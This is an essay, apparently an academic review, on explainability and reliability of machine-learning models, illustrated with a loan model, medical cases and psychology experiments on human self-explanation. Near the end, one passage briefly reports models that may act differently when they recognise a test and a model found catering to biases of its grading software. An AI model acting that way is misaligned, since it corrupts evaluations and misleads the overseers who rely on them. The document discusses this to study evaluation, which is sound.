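The complaint about the word is easy to support. Beisbart and Räz quote one definition that requires people to be able to understand a system's operations, and another that requires them to be able to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data or the model. A chart showing that one missed payment takes 1.0 point from some applicants and 2.5 from others would give readers the knowledge required by the second definition, even if they had never heard of units A and B.

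Lipton finds that "transparency" also has several meanings. It may mean that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that people understand the training method. A person can work through the hidden-layer loan model by hand, although unit A has no intuitive meaning. Mathematicians can prove that training a weighted sum with a million features settles on a single answer, but the sum is too long for anyone to work through.

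People also want interpretability for different reasons. Lipton lists trusting a model, getting ideas about causes, judging whether the model will work in new conditions, giving decision-makers more information, and making decisions fair. "Trust" is itself ambiguous. It can mean confidence that the model will perform well, which a sufficiently accurate model deserves without any interpretation, or it can mean feeling at ease, which an explanation can produce even if it is false. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, gives the example of Amazon, which tells shoppers why it recommends a product. If the aim is only to make shoppers feel more trust or buy more, the best explanation is whichever does that, whether or not it describes the algorithm. A lender could choose the explanations in its refusal letters the same way.

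A law that only required loan models to be "interpretable" would be a bad law, because a lender could not tell whether to publish its model's weights or write clearer rejection letters. People can still need an explanation when the term is vague. A patient with a broken leg needs treatment even though doctors disagree about how to define health. Similarly, an applicant's question about why the lender said no is clear enough without a definition of interpretability.

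Beisbart and Räz suggest explaining the term through understanding, and asking which questions people need to answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues take a more practical approach in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They treat interpretability as impossible to measure directly, so they change how they present a model and measure what people can then do.

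### Ends and means

Hatherley and colleagues list three problems that Krishnan discusses. If doctors cannot follow a system's reasoning, they may not be justified in accepting its output, may fail to notice discrimination, and may have no rational way to settle a disagreement with it. Buijsman (2026) reports in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that Krishnan has an answer to each that does not require interpretability. A system's reliability can justify accepting its output, statistics can reveal discrimination, and knowing which features the system considered may be enough to settle a disagreement.

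Grote also starts from purposes in *The Allure of Simplicity*, where he argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it may keep the models from working well outside their original setting or keep doctors from making good decisions with them.

Beisbart and Räz think Krishnan reaches this conclusion too quickly. They suggest that interpretability might be valuable for its own sake, though this is hard to believe about the weights of a lender's model. Their better reply is that interpretability may be a useful all-purpose means, like money. Workers want wages only to pay for things like groceries and rent, but nobody would tell them to ask for those things instead.

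The comparison with money works quite well for the applicant. An applicant who learns from a letter that two missed payments took 3 points off the score could check the record, argue that a bank failure made the payments late, or decide when to apply again. They may not know which of these to do until the letter arrives. But unlike money, which every shop takes, a single explanation is unlikely to serve everyone's purposes.

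### Does the decision need explaining, or the machine?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that calls for explainable AI wrongly attach the requirement to the system rather than to its decisions. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she can't say why she suddenly started to dance. The harmful act needs explaining, so it would be silly to conclude that all children must be explainable. Similarly, refusing a loan requires an explanation whether a person or a neural network refuses it, while locking a credit card until the customer confirms a payment does not.

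One of his examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He reports that it was right 93% of the time, against 73% for human operators, and recognised cases 30 seconds faster on average. He argues that it cannot cause harm because, if it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it. In a footnote, he concedes that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software detects one, which weakens this argument.

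Sullivan's work gives some support to the view that the requirement for explanation depends on the decision. She compares two opaque risk scores that use postcodes, one used for parole and an imaginary one that selects patients for medical trials. A patient might accept that people from a certain area have a higher risk of cancer, but a prisoner could fairly object that what other people from the same area did is no reason to refuse parole.

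Robbins also argues that someone who checks an explanation must already know which considerations are acceptable, such as debt but not height or skin colour. A lender that knows this, he says, can write those considerations into an ordinary program and has no need for machine learning. He concludes that machine learning should not be used for any decision that requires an explanation, including whether to refuse a loan.

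This underestimates what training does. The lender may know that income, debt and missed payments are acceptable considerations without knowing that a missed payment should lower the score by 1.5 points. People can also recognise a bad reason without being able to list every good one in advance. Robbins's argument about where the requirement belongs is more convincing, and it does not depend on the catch.

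### Finding discrimination and errors

A regulator can compare refusal rates without explaining any decision, but averages can hide what happened to one person. Suppose the lender's model takes a point off for a foreign place of birth and adds a point for living in a district where most foreign-born applicants live. Refusal rates might then be about the same for foreign-born and other applicants. But a foreign-born applicant from another district, who would have scored 1.5 without the deduction, scores 0.5 and is refused a loan.

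An auditor could discover that an applicant was refused a loan because of their place of birth by changing only that detail and running the application again. The finding, "you would have got the loan if you had been born here", is an explanation in the ordinary sense. Some of the proposed substitutes for explanations are therefore explanations themselves, though not of the model's inner workings. Post-hoc explanations are not a safe alternative to the statistics either, since Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which the explanations were themselves biased.

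Errors can be harder to find than discrimination when the test data contain the same flaw as the training data. Lipton and Sullivan both discuss models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. The most accurate was an opaque neural network. A readable model trained on the same records had learned that asthma *lowered* the risk of death. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals put them straight into intensive care, but asthma would not lower the risk for patients sent home. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern, and did not put the network into use.

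The lender could make the same mistake. If it had once given a debt adviser to every borrower with two missed payments, and those borrowers had repaid well, the model might treat two missed payments as a good sign. Its predictions would be accurate on past loans and fail as soon as the lender stopped paying for advisers. Anyone who read the model's weights would probably question them. An analyst who knew about the advisers might also foresee the problem without reading the model, but only if they thought to consider the advisers' effect on repayment.

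The pneumonia case is strong evidence that reading a model can reveal a dangerous error, but weaker evidence that the model in use must be readable, because the error was found without reading the neural network. Post-hoc methods might not have helped. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that such methods may fail to detect misleading patterns that users do not already know about.

### Contesting a refusal

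The applicant needs to see the data, not the reasoning, to correct a typing error. But the applicant might accept every entry and still think that the missed payments should not count, because an employer paid everyone's wages late. Without knowing that the payments affected the decision, the applicant may spend the appeal arguing about debt. A second review by a person might still reverse the decision, but without the applicant knowing what to challenge. Buijsman sees no good alternative to explanations when the dispute is about reasoning.

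Lipton says an explanation helps only if someone could show its claims to be false and there is a way to change the decision if they are. "Two missed payments lowered your score by 3 points" meets the first condition, because the applicant could use a bank statement to show that the payments were made. "You did not meet our lending criteria" gives the applicant little to disprove.

Buijsman also describes a 2021 proposal that lets people suggest a different decision rule, which a system then tests against the existing one. He objects that when nobody knows where an opaque model's decision boundary lies, it is hard to say what the new rule corrects. The lender could still compare how the two rules would have performed on past loans, which might get the applicant a better rule but would not explain what was wrong with the old one.

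### Scientific understanding

Explanation comes closest to being wanted for itself in science. An economist might study the lender's model to learn why people default. As Sullivan argued about melanoma, outside evidence can provide much of this understanding even if the model stays opaque. But researchers couldn't identify any new pattern the opaque model had found, so they couldn't test it. Lipton adds that such patterns are only associations, so they can suggest hypotheses about causes but can't establish them.

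Beisbart and Räz note that even scientists usually want to understand the phenomenon, and the model is a means to that. Robbins accepts that explanations have this use but denies that anyone is obliged to provide them. Researchers may be disappointed if an accurate weather model is unexplained, but nobody has wronged them.

### Do explanations help people decide when to rely on a model?

A loan officer who thinks an applicant is a safe risk has to decide whether to overrule a score of 0.5. Krishnan's suggestion is useful if the officer has information the model did not use, such as news of a new job, but less useful if the officer only gives the missed payments a different weight than the model does. It seems obvious that showing the officer the model's weights would help.

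Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a similar idea in four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model that predicted each price as a weighted sum of facts about the apartment. Everyone saw the same eight facts and the same predictions, but the researchers varied whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and whether participants could see its weights. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

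In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights followed theirs. They would have done better to follow the model more closely, because on average it was more accurate than they were.

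The researchers also included an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and so predicted far too high a price. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake *less* than people who could not. The later experiments looked for the reason:

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Correcting the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
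| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Worse with visible weights |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to typical US prices | Worse with visible weights |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | People with visible weights did better than in experiments 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a note pointing out unusual apartments | Worse with visible weights, but almost no difference with the note |

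Experiment 3 also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ meaningfully between the two-feature model with visible weights and the eight-feature model with hidden ones.

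The researchers suspect that information overload kept people who were busy with the weights from noticing that the apartment was odd. A loan officer studying a printout of weights might similarly overlook an income entered as 40 instead of 4. A warning that the figure is unusual would probably help more than the printout.

The experiments are large and well controlled, but the evidence on mistakes comes from only two unusual apartments, and the result was clear only for the imaginary one, which has no true price. A loan officer who used the same model every day might also get used to the weights. The participants were in the officer's position, not the applicant's, so the results provide little evidence about whether explanations help people contest decisions.

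The evidence in later surveys is mixed. Buijsman reports that showing people how much each feature mattered, or what change would have altered the output, has done little to improve how they rely on systems or how well they perform overall. He suggests that these methods failed to explain anything, since people shown their results were often no better at predicting the system's outputs. That cannot be the full explanation, because participants who saw the two-feature model's weights predicted its outputs better but still made no better use of it.

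Buijsman finds more promise in explanations designed to make a particular output easy to check. Studies from 2023 and 2025 found that such explanations reduced overreliance and improved performance. In a 2024 study, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers with or without explanations. Those who got only answers relied on it more, even after it began to make more mistakes.

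Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw heatmaps. But they also cite studies in which explanations made people more likely to defer to the system, or made the person and system together perform worse. In another study, explanations with no content produced about as much trust as real ones. Hatherley and colleagues suggest, among other things, having people record their own judgment before they see the system's, which fits the third apartment experiment and would cost a lender almost nothing.

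### How true does an explanation have to be?

Rudin objected that post-hoc explanations do not match what the model did. Hatherley and colleagues reply that approximations can still be useful. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false, and a doctor who can predict how a system's output would change with its input can better judge how much weight to give it. Hatherley and colleagues recommend combining post-hoc explanations with information about who built the system, how they tested it and where it is known to fail.

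This is a good defence of explanations for doctors, but it does not extend to every purpose. An approximation that is right for most loan applications may help a loan officer notice a score that looks wrong. But it could mislead an applicant about what to change, just as a justification found after the decision could. Hatherley and colleagues themselves warn that insincere justifications are not a reliable guide to action. Krishnan's advice to name the goal helps here, because how accurate an explanation must be depends on how someone will use it.

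### Defending one's own interests

The most important reply to the means-and-ends argument is moral. Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a right to explanations because they need them for informed self-advocacy. Self-advocacy in her sense, as Buijsman reports it, includes presenting one's interests, navigating a system of rules to reach one's goals, and holding others to account for mistakes or unfairness. Others appeal to people's control over their own lives, or argue that power over people is not legitimate without explanations, even when it produces the best results.

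On this view, explanation is still a means, but one that is hard to replace. If an ombudsman silently reviewed every loan refusal and reversed all the wrong ones, applicants would get any loan they deserved, but without an explanation they could not plan for the next application or argue that the rules were unfair. The lender could tell an applicant to try again in March, but the applicant would have to take even good advice on trust.

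Robbins would object that explanations should go to the person using the system, because most applicants cannot judge whether a given level of debt justifies a refusal. Most applicants do lack that knowledge, but they can tell whether the debt figure is correct and take it to somebody who knows about lending.

Buijsman accepts that much self-advocacy is possible without explaining a model. If a lender published its goals, error rates and tests for bias, applicants could protest against the system as a whole, though they still could not challenge an individual decision. He also accepts that current methods cannot properly explain many AI systems, so strictly requiring explanations would rule these systems out wherever the stakes are high. He proposes explaining the decision without explaining the model. In his example, a health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score highly enough.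 Employees examine the rest without AI, so somebody can give a reason for every rejection.

The lender could do the same by automatically approving applications with high scores and sending the rest to officers who never see the score. The applicant with two missed payments would then get either a loan or a reason from a person. But the officers would know that the model hadn't approved any of the applications they received, which might make them more likely to refuse. The lender could guard against this by mixing in some that the model had approved.

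## Is a record of reliability enough without an explanation?

A lender that automatically approves applicants with high scores may be relying on a model it cannot explain. It does so because borrowers with high scores have usually repaid. Doctors rely on many treatments in the same way, and some philosophers think a good enough record can justify trust in an opaque model too.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

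In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque models in medicine, arguing that careful evidence that a treatment works matters more than a theory of why it does. He noted that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works. They have also used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, although its mechanism is still uncertain.

He adds that relying on theories has sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes as much breast tissue as possible, because they believed it made cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer. They ended the trial early because these people got lung cancer and died more often than the control group.

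London concludes that where people know little about causes, a model's accuracy matters more than whether anyone can explain it. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something to offset the less accurate diagnoses. His *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* reports that professionals routinely overestimate their ability at tasks where statistical methods often do better, so doctors' confidence is not a safe guide either. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues similarly argued in 2021 that health care should put validation ahead of explanation.

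Aspirin and lithium are good evidence that doctors can responsibly prescribe a drug without knowing how it works. The mastectomy case shows the danger of trusting a plausible theory without testing it, though it doesn't show that a correct explanation would be useless. The argument is weaker when it compares models to drugs. A drug trial measures whether patients get better, whereas a test on old records measures only whether a model's answers match those records. Aspirin is also the same substance in every hospital, while a model's accuracy may depend on how one hospital writes its records.

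London's proposals deal with much of this. He wants developers to state which tasks a model is for, test it on data from several settings, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and keep checking it afterwards. A single accuracy figure falls far short of these requirements. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that such trials are hard to run well, because randomised trials of models raise methodological problems that drug trials do not.

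The argument also applies better to some decisions than to others. London accepts that structural engineers should be able to explain a bridge, because they understand the relevant causes well. Nobody understands the causes of loan repayment that well, so the lender could use his argument. But a patient mainly wants to recover, while a refused applicant may want to contest the decision, and the model's record gives the applicant nothing specific to contest.

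### Computational reliabilism

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) offers a general theory of when people can believe results they cannot check step by step. It builds on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrated this with espresso machines. If a reliable machine makes a good cup and a bad machine makes one by luck, the reliable machine's next cup is more likely to be good.

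Durán and Formanek apply this to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism:

S's belief in p at time t is justified if it results from m

Here S is a person, p is a claim about the results and m is a reliable simulation. Buijsman and Durán note that the account extends to machine learning. A bank manager could then be justified in believing that an applicant will repay as long as the belief comes from a reliable model, even if the manager has never heard of unit A.

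The theory answers a sceptical worry. If people had to check every step of a calculation to be justified in believing its result, scientists would be justified in believing hardly any results of large simulations. Durán and Formanek don't require every step of the simulation to be checked, but they still want reasons for trusting whatever shows it to be reliable. Schelling's checkerboard model, for instance, is no use if the program that scatters the coins at random is faulty, so someone has to test that program too. They admit they cannot say where this chain of tests ends.

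They name four sources of reliability. The last column applies them to the lender.

| Source | What it involves | What the lender could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that the program calculates what it should and that its results fit the world | Tests of the code, and a comparison of scores with later repayments |
| Robustness analysis | Seeing whether different models give the same result | Several kinds of model that favour the same applicants |
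| History of use | Past successes and failures | Years of lending with the same model |
| Expert knowledge | The judgement of specialists | Credit analysts' opinion of the scores |

Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion rather weak by itself, and verification and validation stronger, but they give no way to measure how much each contributes. Buijsman and Durán also observe that the account leaves open how these sources combine and in which range of cases they make a model reliable.

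Agreement between models is probably weaker evidence in machine learning than in simulation. Durán and Formanek give the example of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing movement between areas. If two models this different agree, the agreement is unlikely to be due to a quirk in either. But two loan models trained on the same records may agree because the records are misleading.

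In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to algorithms in general, including deep networks. He now groups the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator": technical performance, scientific practice and the social construction of reliability. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes the last as the social processes by which different communities come to accept a system. On the new definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it came from a reliable system. Such a system is right most of the time, and its makers and users have built, used and maintained it in line with these indicators. Formanek's chapter in a collection edited by Durán and Pozzi (2026) goes further, at least in its title, *How I Stopped Worrying and Learned to Love Opacity*.

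### Accurate and still unreliable

Durán's main example shows that he wants more than a good score. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people who had criminal convictions or were wanted by the police from people with no convictions. Durán reports that it classified about 95% of faces correctly, but the figure he cites is actually the chance that the network would rate a random "criminal" photograph above a random "non-criminal" one. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained the network again, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result did not come simply from memorising the examples.

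Under computational reliabilism, this classifier is still unreliable. Durán points out that Ptolemy's astronomy made accurate predictions from a mistaken account of how planets move, and that developers can raise a model's accuracy by selecting data and adjusting settings.

The verdict is sensible, but the theory relies on understanding more than it first appears to. The obvious objection to the classifier is that no accepted science links the shape of a face to crime. Sullivan would call this link uncertainty, and people need some idea of what a model responds to before they can judge the link. Durán describes the network as using features such as the distance between the eyes. If it had used the lighting instead, the scientific objection would have been different.

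Grote and colleagues also argue that a history of successful use and expert approval count as evidence only where a field has settled standards for using models. In courts and hospitals, people still disagree about how much weight to give a model, so the theory may assume the guidance it is supposed to provide. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) sets out three problems for the theory, one of which is that a device's internal features may be essential to its reliability.

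### What an average can hide

Statistics can say how far to trust a test result, but only on certain conditions. The test cases must be a random sample of the cases the model will meet, and nobody may have used them to choose the model. A lender that trains 100 models and keeps whichever does best on the test data will get a flattering figure. When the conditions hold, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality applies:

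chance that the test result is wrong by at least δ ≤ 2e^(−2Nδ²)

N is the number of test cases and δ is the size of the error. With 10,000 cases, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by two percentage points or more is below 0.1%.

Now suppose that a medical model gets 95% of those 10,000 cases right but only 60% in a group that makes up 2% of them:

| | Cases | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
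| Small group | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 9,380 | 95.7% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The model is wrong about two in five patients in the small group. Nobody would notice this from its overall accuracy, which would rise by only 0.7 points if the model did as well for these patients as for everyone else.

With 200 cases, Hoeffding's inequality doesn't usefully limit the chance of an error of two points or more, because the upper bound it gives is greater than 1. But it puts the chance of an error of ten points or more below 4%, so 200 cases are enough to expose a gap this large. Knowing which group to examine is harder. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each patient define more than a million possible groups, far more than there are patients in the test.

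This affects the advice to defer to whichever is more reliable. If a doctor is right 90% of the time with every kind of patient, the model is the better choice on average, but the doctor is better for the small group. Hatherley points out that comparing a doctor and a system across a whole population, a local community or patients with one disease can give different answers. There may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison. A narrower group resembles the patient more closely but provides fewer cases to learn from, and for a very unusual patient there may be none.

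An average also counts every mistake equally. Humphreys has argued that people should stop trusting an algorithm that makes a few outrageous errors, even if the errors are too rare to affect the statistics. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* replies to this objection. Humphreys seems right when the error casts doubt on the rest of the record. If a model diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray of an empty table, it may have been using something other than lungs in its earlier diagnoses too. A freak mistake with no such implication is a weaker reason to disregard 10,000 good results.

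### The asthma rule

The pneumonia model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 is a useful test of how much validation can show. It treated asthma as a good sign because the asthma patients in its records had gone straight to intensive care. According to Kaminski (2023), the problem came to light when Caruana's colleague Ambrosino, who had developed a model made of if-then rules, noticed a "strange rule" that recommended treating patients with a history of asthma as low-risk outpatients.

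Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed this, because those records would have contained the same pattern and the rule would have raised the model's score.

London, by contrast, argues that the model in this case was correct about the risk of dying *under the usual care*, and that the mistake was using it to decide who needed care. Doctors could have used it to find patients who were doing badly under standard treatment and might benefit from more. He adds that if the records had detailed each patient's treatment, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He concludes that developers should say exactly which decision a model is for, and test it on that decision.

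This is a good diagnosis of the error, but someone still had to notice that the data didn't fit the question. The trial that London recommends might have revealed the error. Suppose that in a trial 2,000 patients go home because the model puts their risk of death at 1%, and 100 of them have asthma. The model predicts 20 deaths. If 8% of the asthma patients and 1% of the others die, there are 27 deaths. Seven extra deaths among 2,000 people could be chance. Eight deaths among the asthma patients, where the model predicted one, would be hard to dismiss, but the researchers would notice them only if they looked at those patients separately.

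Doctors would probably have thought to do that with asthma, because it affects the lungs, but they might not have with a feature that nobody suspected. Ambrosino found the rule by reading it, before any patient was sent home and died because of it.

### When conditions change

A record of reliability shows how a model performed under the conditions in which the record was collected, and those conditions can change. Grote and colleagues note that some early symptoms of COVID-19 stopped being good predictors as the virus mutated. Using a model can also change the outcome it predicts, as when a forecast of infections affects the decision to end a lockdown. In Hatherley's example, a celebrity is diagnosed with a rare disease and many more people ask their doctors about it, so the patients no longer resemble those in the training data.

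Buijsman and Durán discuss a neural network that replaces part of a climate model. It did well on its test set but failed when sea-surface temperatures were more than 4 kelvin higher, which was outside its training data. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh attributes the failure to the network not representing the physical processes involved. By contrast, AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, does very well partly because scientists already have an almost complete library of the basic structures. Few of the proteins it is given are therefore unlike those in its training data.

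The climate researchers could find the limit because they had a slower physical model that could simulate warmer conditions. The lender has nothing comparable for the next recession. It could test its model on records from the last one, but those borrowers may have had different jobs and debts.

A model's accuracy can stay the same while its answers become much less trustworthy. About 40% of the photographs in Wu and Zhang's data showed people with a conviction or wanted by the police. If their network really did classify 95% of the people in each group correctly, about 93% of the people it labelled criminal would have belonged in that group. If the police used it in a town of 10,000 where 100 people had criminal records, it would correctly label 95 of them criminal but wrongly label 495 others, so only about 16% of the people it labelled criminal would have a record.

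Grote and colleagues report one response, a 2023 proposal by Buijsman that a process need only be reliable in circumstances similar to the present case. A model that assesses loans today would then not have to be reliable in every possible economy. But someone has to decide which similarities matter, and that depends on what the model uses. Two X-rays may look alike to a doctor even though only one has a note in the margin that a network has learned to rely on. So it is difficult to tell which new cases a record of reliability covers without knowing something about how the model works.

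Updates create the update opacity discussed earlier, and they also raise the question of whether a system's old record still applies. If two hospitals update their copies of a system separately, success with one copy is no longer straightforward evidence about the other copy.

### From a justified belief to a justified action

Even a justified belief may not be enough to act on. Suppose the lender earns $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $12,000 when one defaults. A reliable model gives each of 100 applicants a 90% chance of repaying. If the manager believed that each applicant would repay, that belief would be right about nine times out of ten, but lending to all of them would earn about $90,000 and lose about $120,000. A doctor might likewise be justified in believing that a mole is harmless and still be right to remove it, because leaving a cancerous mole would be much worse than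 an unnecessary operation.

A good record can help to supply the probabilities and losses that these calculations need, so the calculations don't count against opaque models as such. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* raises a more serious objection by distinguishing epistemic from moral justification. It argues that people who rely on machine learning implicitly accept reliabilism, which concerns whether a belief is warranted. Whether the belief morally justifies treating a person in a certain way is a separate question. The manager may have excellent evidence that an applicant is likely to default and still owe the applicant a reason, or be wrong to use their place of birth.

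Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, try to bring the two sides of this question closer together. They argue that any assessment of a system's reliability must consider who uses it and what is ethically at stake, and that this requires institutions to divide up the work. That division would suit a hospital, where a doctor cannot test every system. On this view, whether a model counts as reliable depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so a model might be reliable enough to sort applications but not to refuse them. Assessing reliability this way still does not give a refused applicant the reason for the decision.

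### Systems without a fixed task

A general-purpose language model's record of reliability is harder to interpret because the model has no fixed task. Grote and colleagues ask whether anyone can test a model on unseen data when its training data include much of the internet, and how anyone can estimate its performance precisely when its use has no clear bounds.

An average is even less informative here than in the medical example. Suppose a chatbot answers 98% of programming questions correctly, 90% of legal questions and 70% of questions about drug doses. A test with equal numbers of each would give it 86%. A programmer would find it much more accurate than that, and a nurse asking about doses would find it much less accurate. No single mix of test questions is right for everyone.

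Computational reliabilism faces the same problem when we try to specify the process m. "Asking a chatbot" has a long record but covers tasks with little in common, while "asking this version about children's doses of this drug" fits the nurse's case but may have no record at all. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects reliabilism about people's beliefs too. With a loan model, the lender can at least start with the task it built the model for. London's proposal to restrict systems to validated tasks would work for a hospital that uses a language model only to summarise letters, but it would rule out most of what people do with chatbots.

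Developers often test models with exam questions instead. Grote and colleagues see this as a shift from measuring accuracy towards assessing reasoning. A medical student who passes an exam probably knows a good deal that the exam did not cover. It is less clear that a model's pass supports the same conclusion, because similar questions may have appeared in its training data.

If some models behave differently when they recognise a test, as Rost suggests, the statistical guarantee fails, because it depends on test cases being a fair sample of cases in use. Testing such a model on a million more questions would only measure more precisely how it behaves in tests. A developer who relies on test results alone would therefore need some reason to think that the model cannot distinguish tests from actual use.

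The developer could check a sample of real conversations instead. This measures performance in actual use, but only after any harm has happened, and many answers are hard to check. If a user turns down a job on a chatbot's advice, for example, it may never become clear whether that was the right choice.

Looking inside a model can provide evidence that tests do not. Gurnee and colleagues' lens, for example, picked up signs that a model was catering to the supposed biases of the software grading it. A high grade from that software would have been poor evidence of good answers. But Grote and colleagues warn that leading explanation methods can be wrong, can disagree with one another and can be deliberately manipulated. A developer who uses them to check a language model therefore has to test the methods too, preferably on models whose faults are already known.

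## Are human decisions any more transparent?

People who argue that machine learning has a black box problem usually assume that human decision-makers can explain their decisions. Zerilli and colleagues believe that people often cannot give the real reasons for what they decide. They accuse critics of opaque models of a double standard, because the critics demand a level of transparency from machines that nobody has ever demanded from people.

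### The argument in premises

Zerilli and colleagues do not number their premises, but the argument needs four:

1. Human decision-makers are opaque too.
2. People accept reasons from them without an account of what their neurons were doing.
3. How much transparency a decision requires depends on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine makes it.
4. Machines can provide reasons of the same kind.

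It follows that nobody should insist on an account of a machine's inner workings either.

Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett for the second premise. He distinguished three ways to explain how something behaves: by its physics, by its design, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires, which he called the intentional stance. Suppose Mary stays at home on a Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. That explains her decision well, and a list of the states of billions of neurons would not help anyone understand why she stayed in. Zerilli and colleagues think a judge's reasons for a sentence have the same form but involve more beliefs.

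They defend the third premise against the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people. They reply that a supreme court can too, as can an official who sends an army to war, and that higher stakes call for more transparency from any decision-maker, human or machine. They allow one exception, saying that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

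For the fourth premise, they point to explanations that report how much each factor counted or what would have changed the result. In one example, an insurer tells a driver that they would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of their driving had been at night.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, states the argument more bluntly: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, so the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. In this form, the second step is doubtful, because being as transparent as humans does not make AI transparent enough. If loan officers and loan models are equally hard to follow, perhaps applicants deserve more transparency from both.

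### How well do people know their own reasons?

The classic evidence for the first premise comes from psychology. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments that changed people's behavior and also asked about their feelings. In one, people took painful electric shocks during a learning task and then agreed to do it again. Some were told that the research was very important, others only that the experimenter was curious. The second group learned faster and reacted less strongly to the shocks, as if they had justified their choice by deciding the shocks did not hurt much. But they did not report significantly less pain.

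In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and their opinions shifted towards what they had written. When the researchers asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as their old one, without noticing that it had changed.

Nisbett and Wilson also asked the researchers behind these studies how closely people's reports matched their behaviour. Only three researchers still had the data and could work out the correlations, which were all close to zero.

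In their best-known experiment, people in a shop compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, they gave reasons such as the quality of the fabric, and nobody mentioned the position.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by remembering how they decided. These explanations are therefore often right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is not. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the sceptical conclusions that others have drawn from the stocking experiment, arguing that they rest on a mistake about what introspection is supposed to detect.

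If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a loan officer's explanation is hard to interpret. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks that human credit checkers favor well-groomed applicants over unshaven ones. An officer put off by an applicant's appearance would look for a plausible reason, find two missed payments in the file and sincerely cite them. An officer who refused the loan because of the missed payments would give the same explanation.

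These experiments compare groups, so they cannot show that a particular person's explanation was wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to show this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked the person to explain the choice.

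Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Including every switch they identified afterwards, even doubtful cases, raised the figure to no more than 26%. Participants noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces looked less alike.

The explanations for switched photographs were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for ordinary ones. Some people cited features that only the face they had not chosen had; someone who had picked a blonde woman, for instance, might say they chose her for her dark hair. Others described the face they had originally chosen, praising its smile although the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.

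The experiment shows that people can sincerely give reasons that cannot have been theirs, and that a listener may be unable to tell. It does not establish how often people do this when no one is tricking them. Johansson and colleagues mention the possibility that invented reasons are the norm, but call it a radical reading. They also have no doubt that most participants would have noticed the switches if told to look for them. A loan officer, who works from a file and written criteria, has more to go on than someone explaining why a face is attractive.

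Zerilli and colleagues take much of their evidence from the courts, where decision-makers have training and a duty to give reasons. They cite a review which found that prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors similarly, although most try hard to be impartial. They add that a judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search for a precedent to support it. An appeal may not expose this, because higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable.

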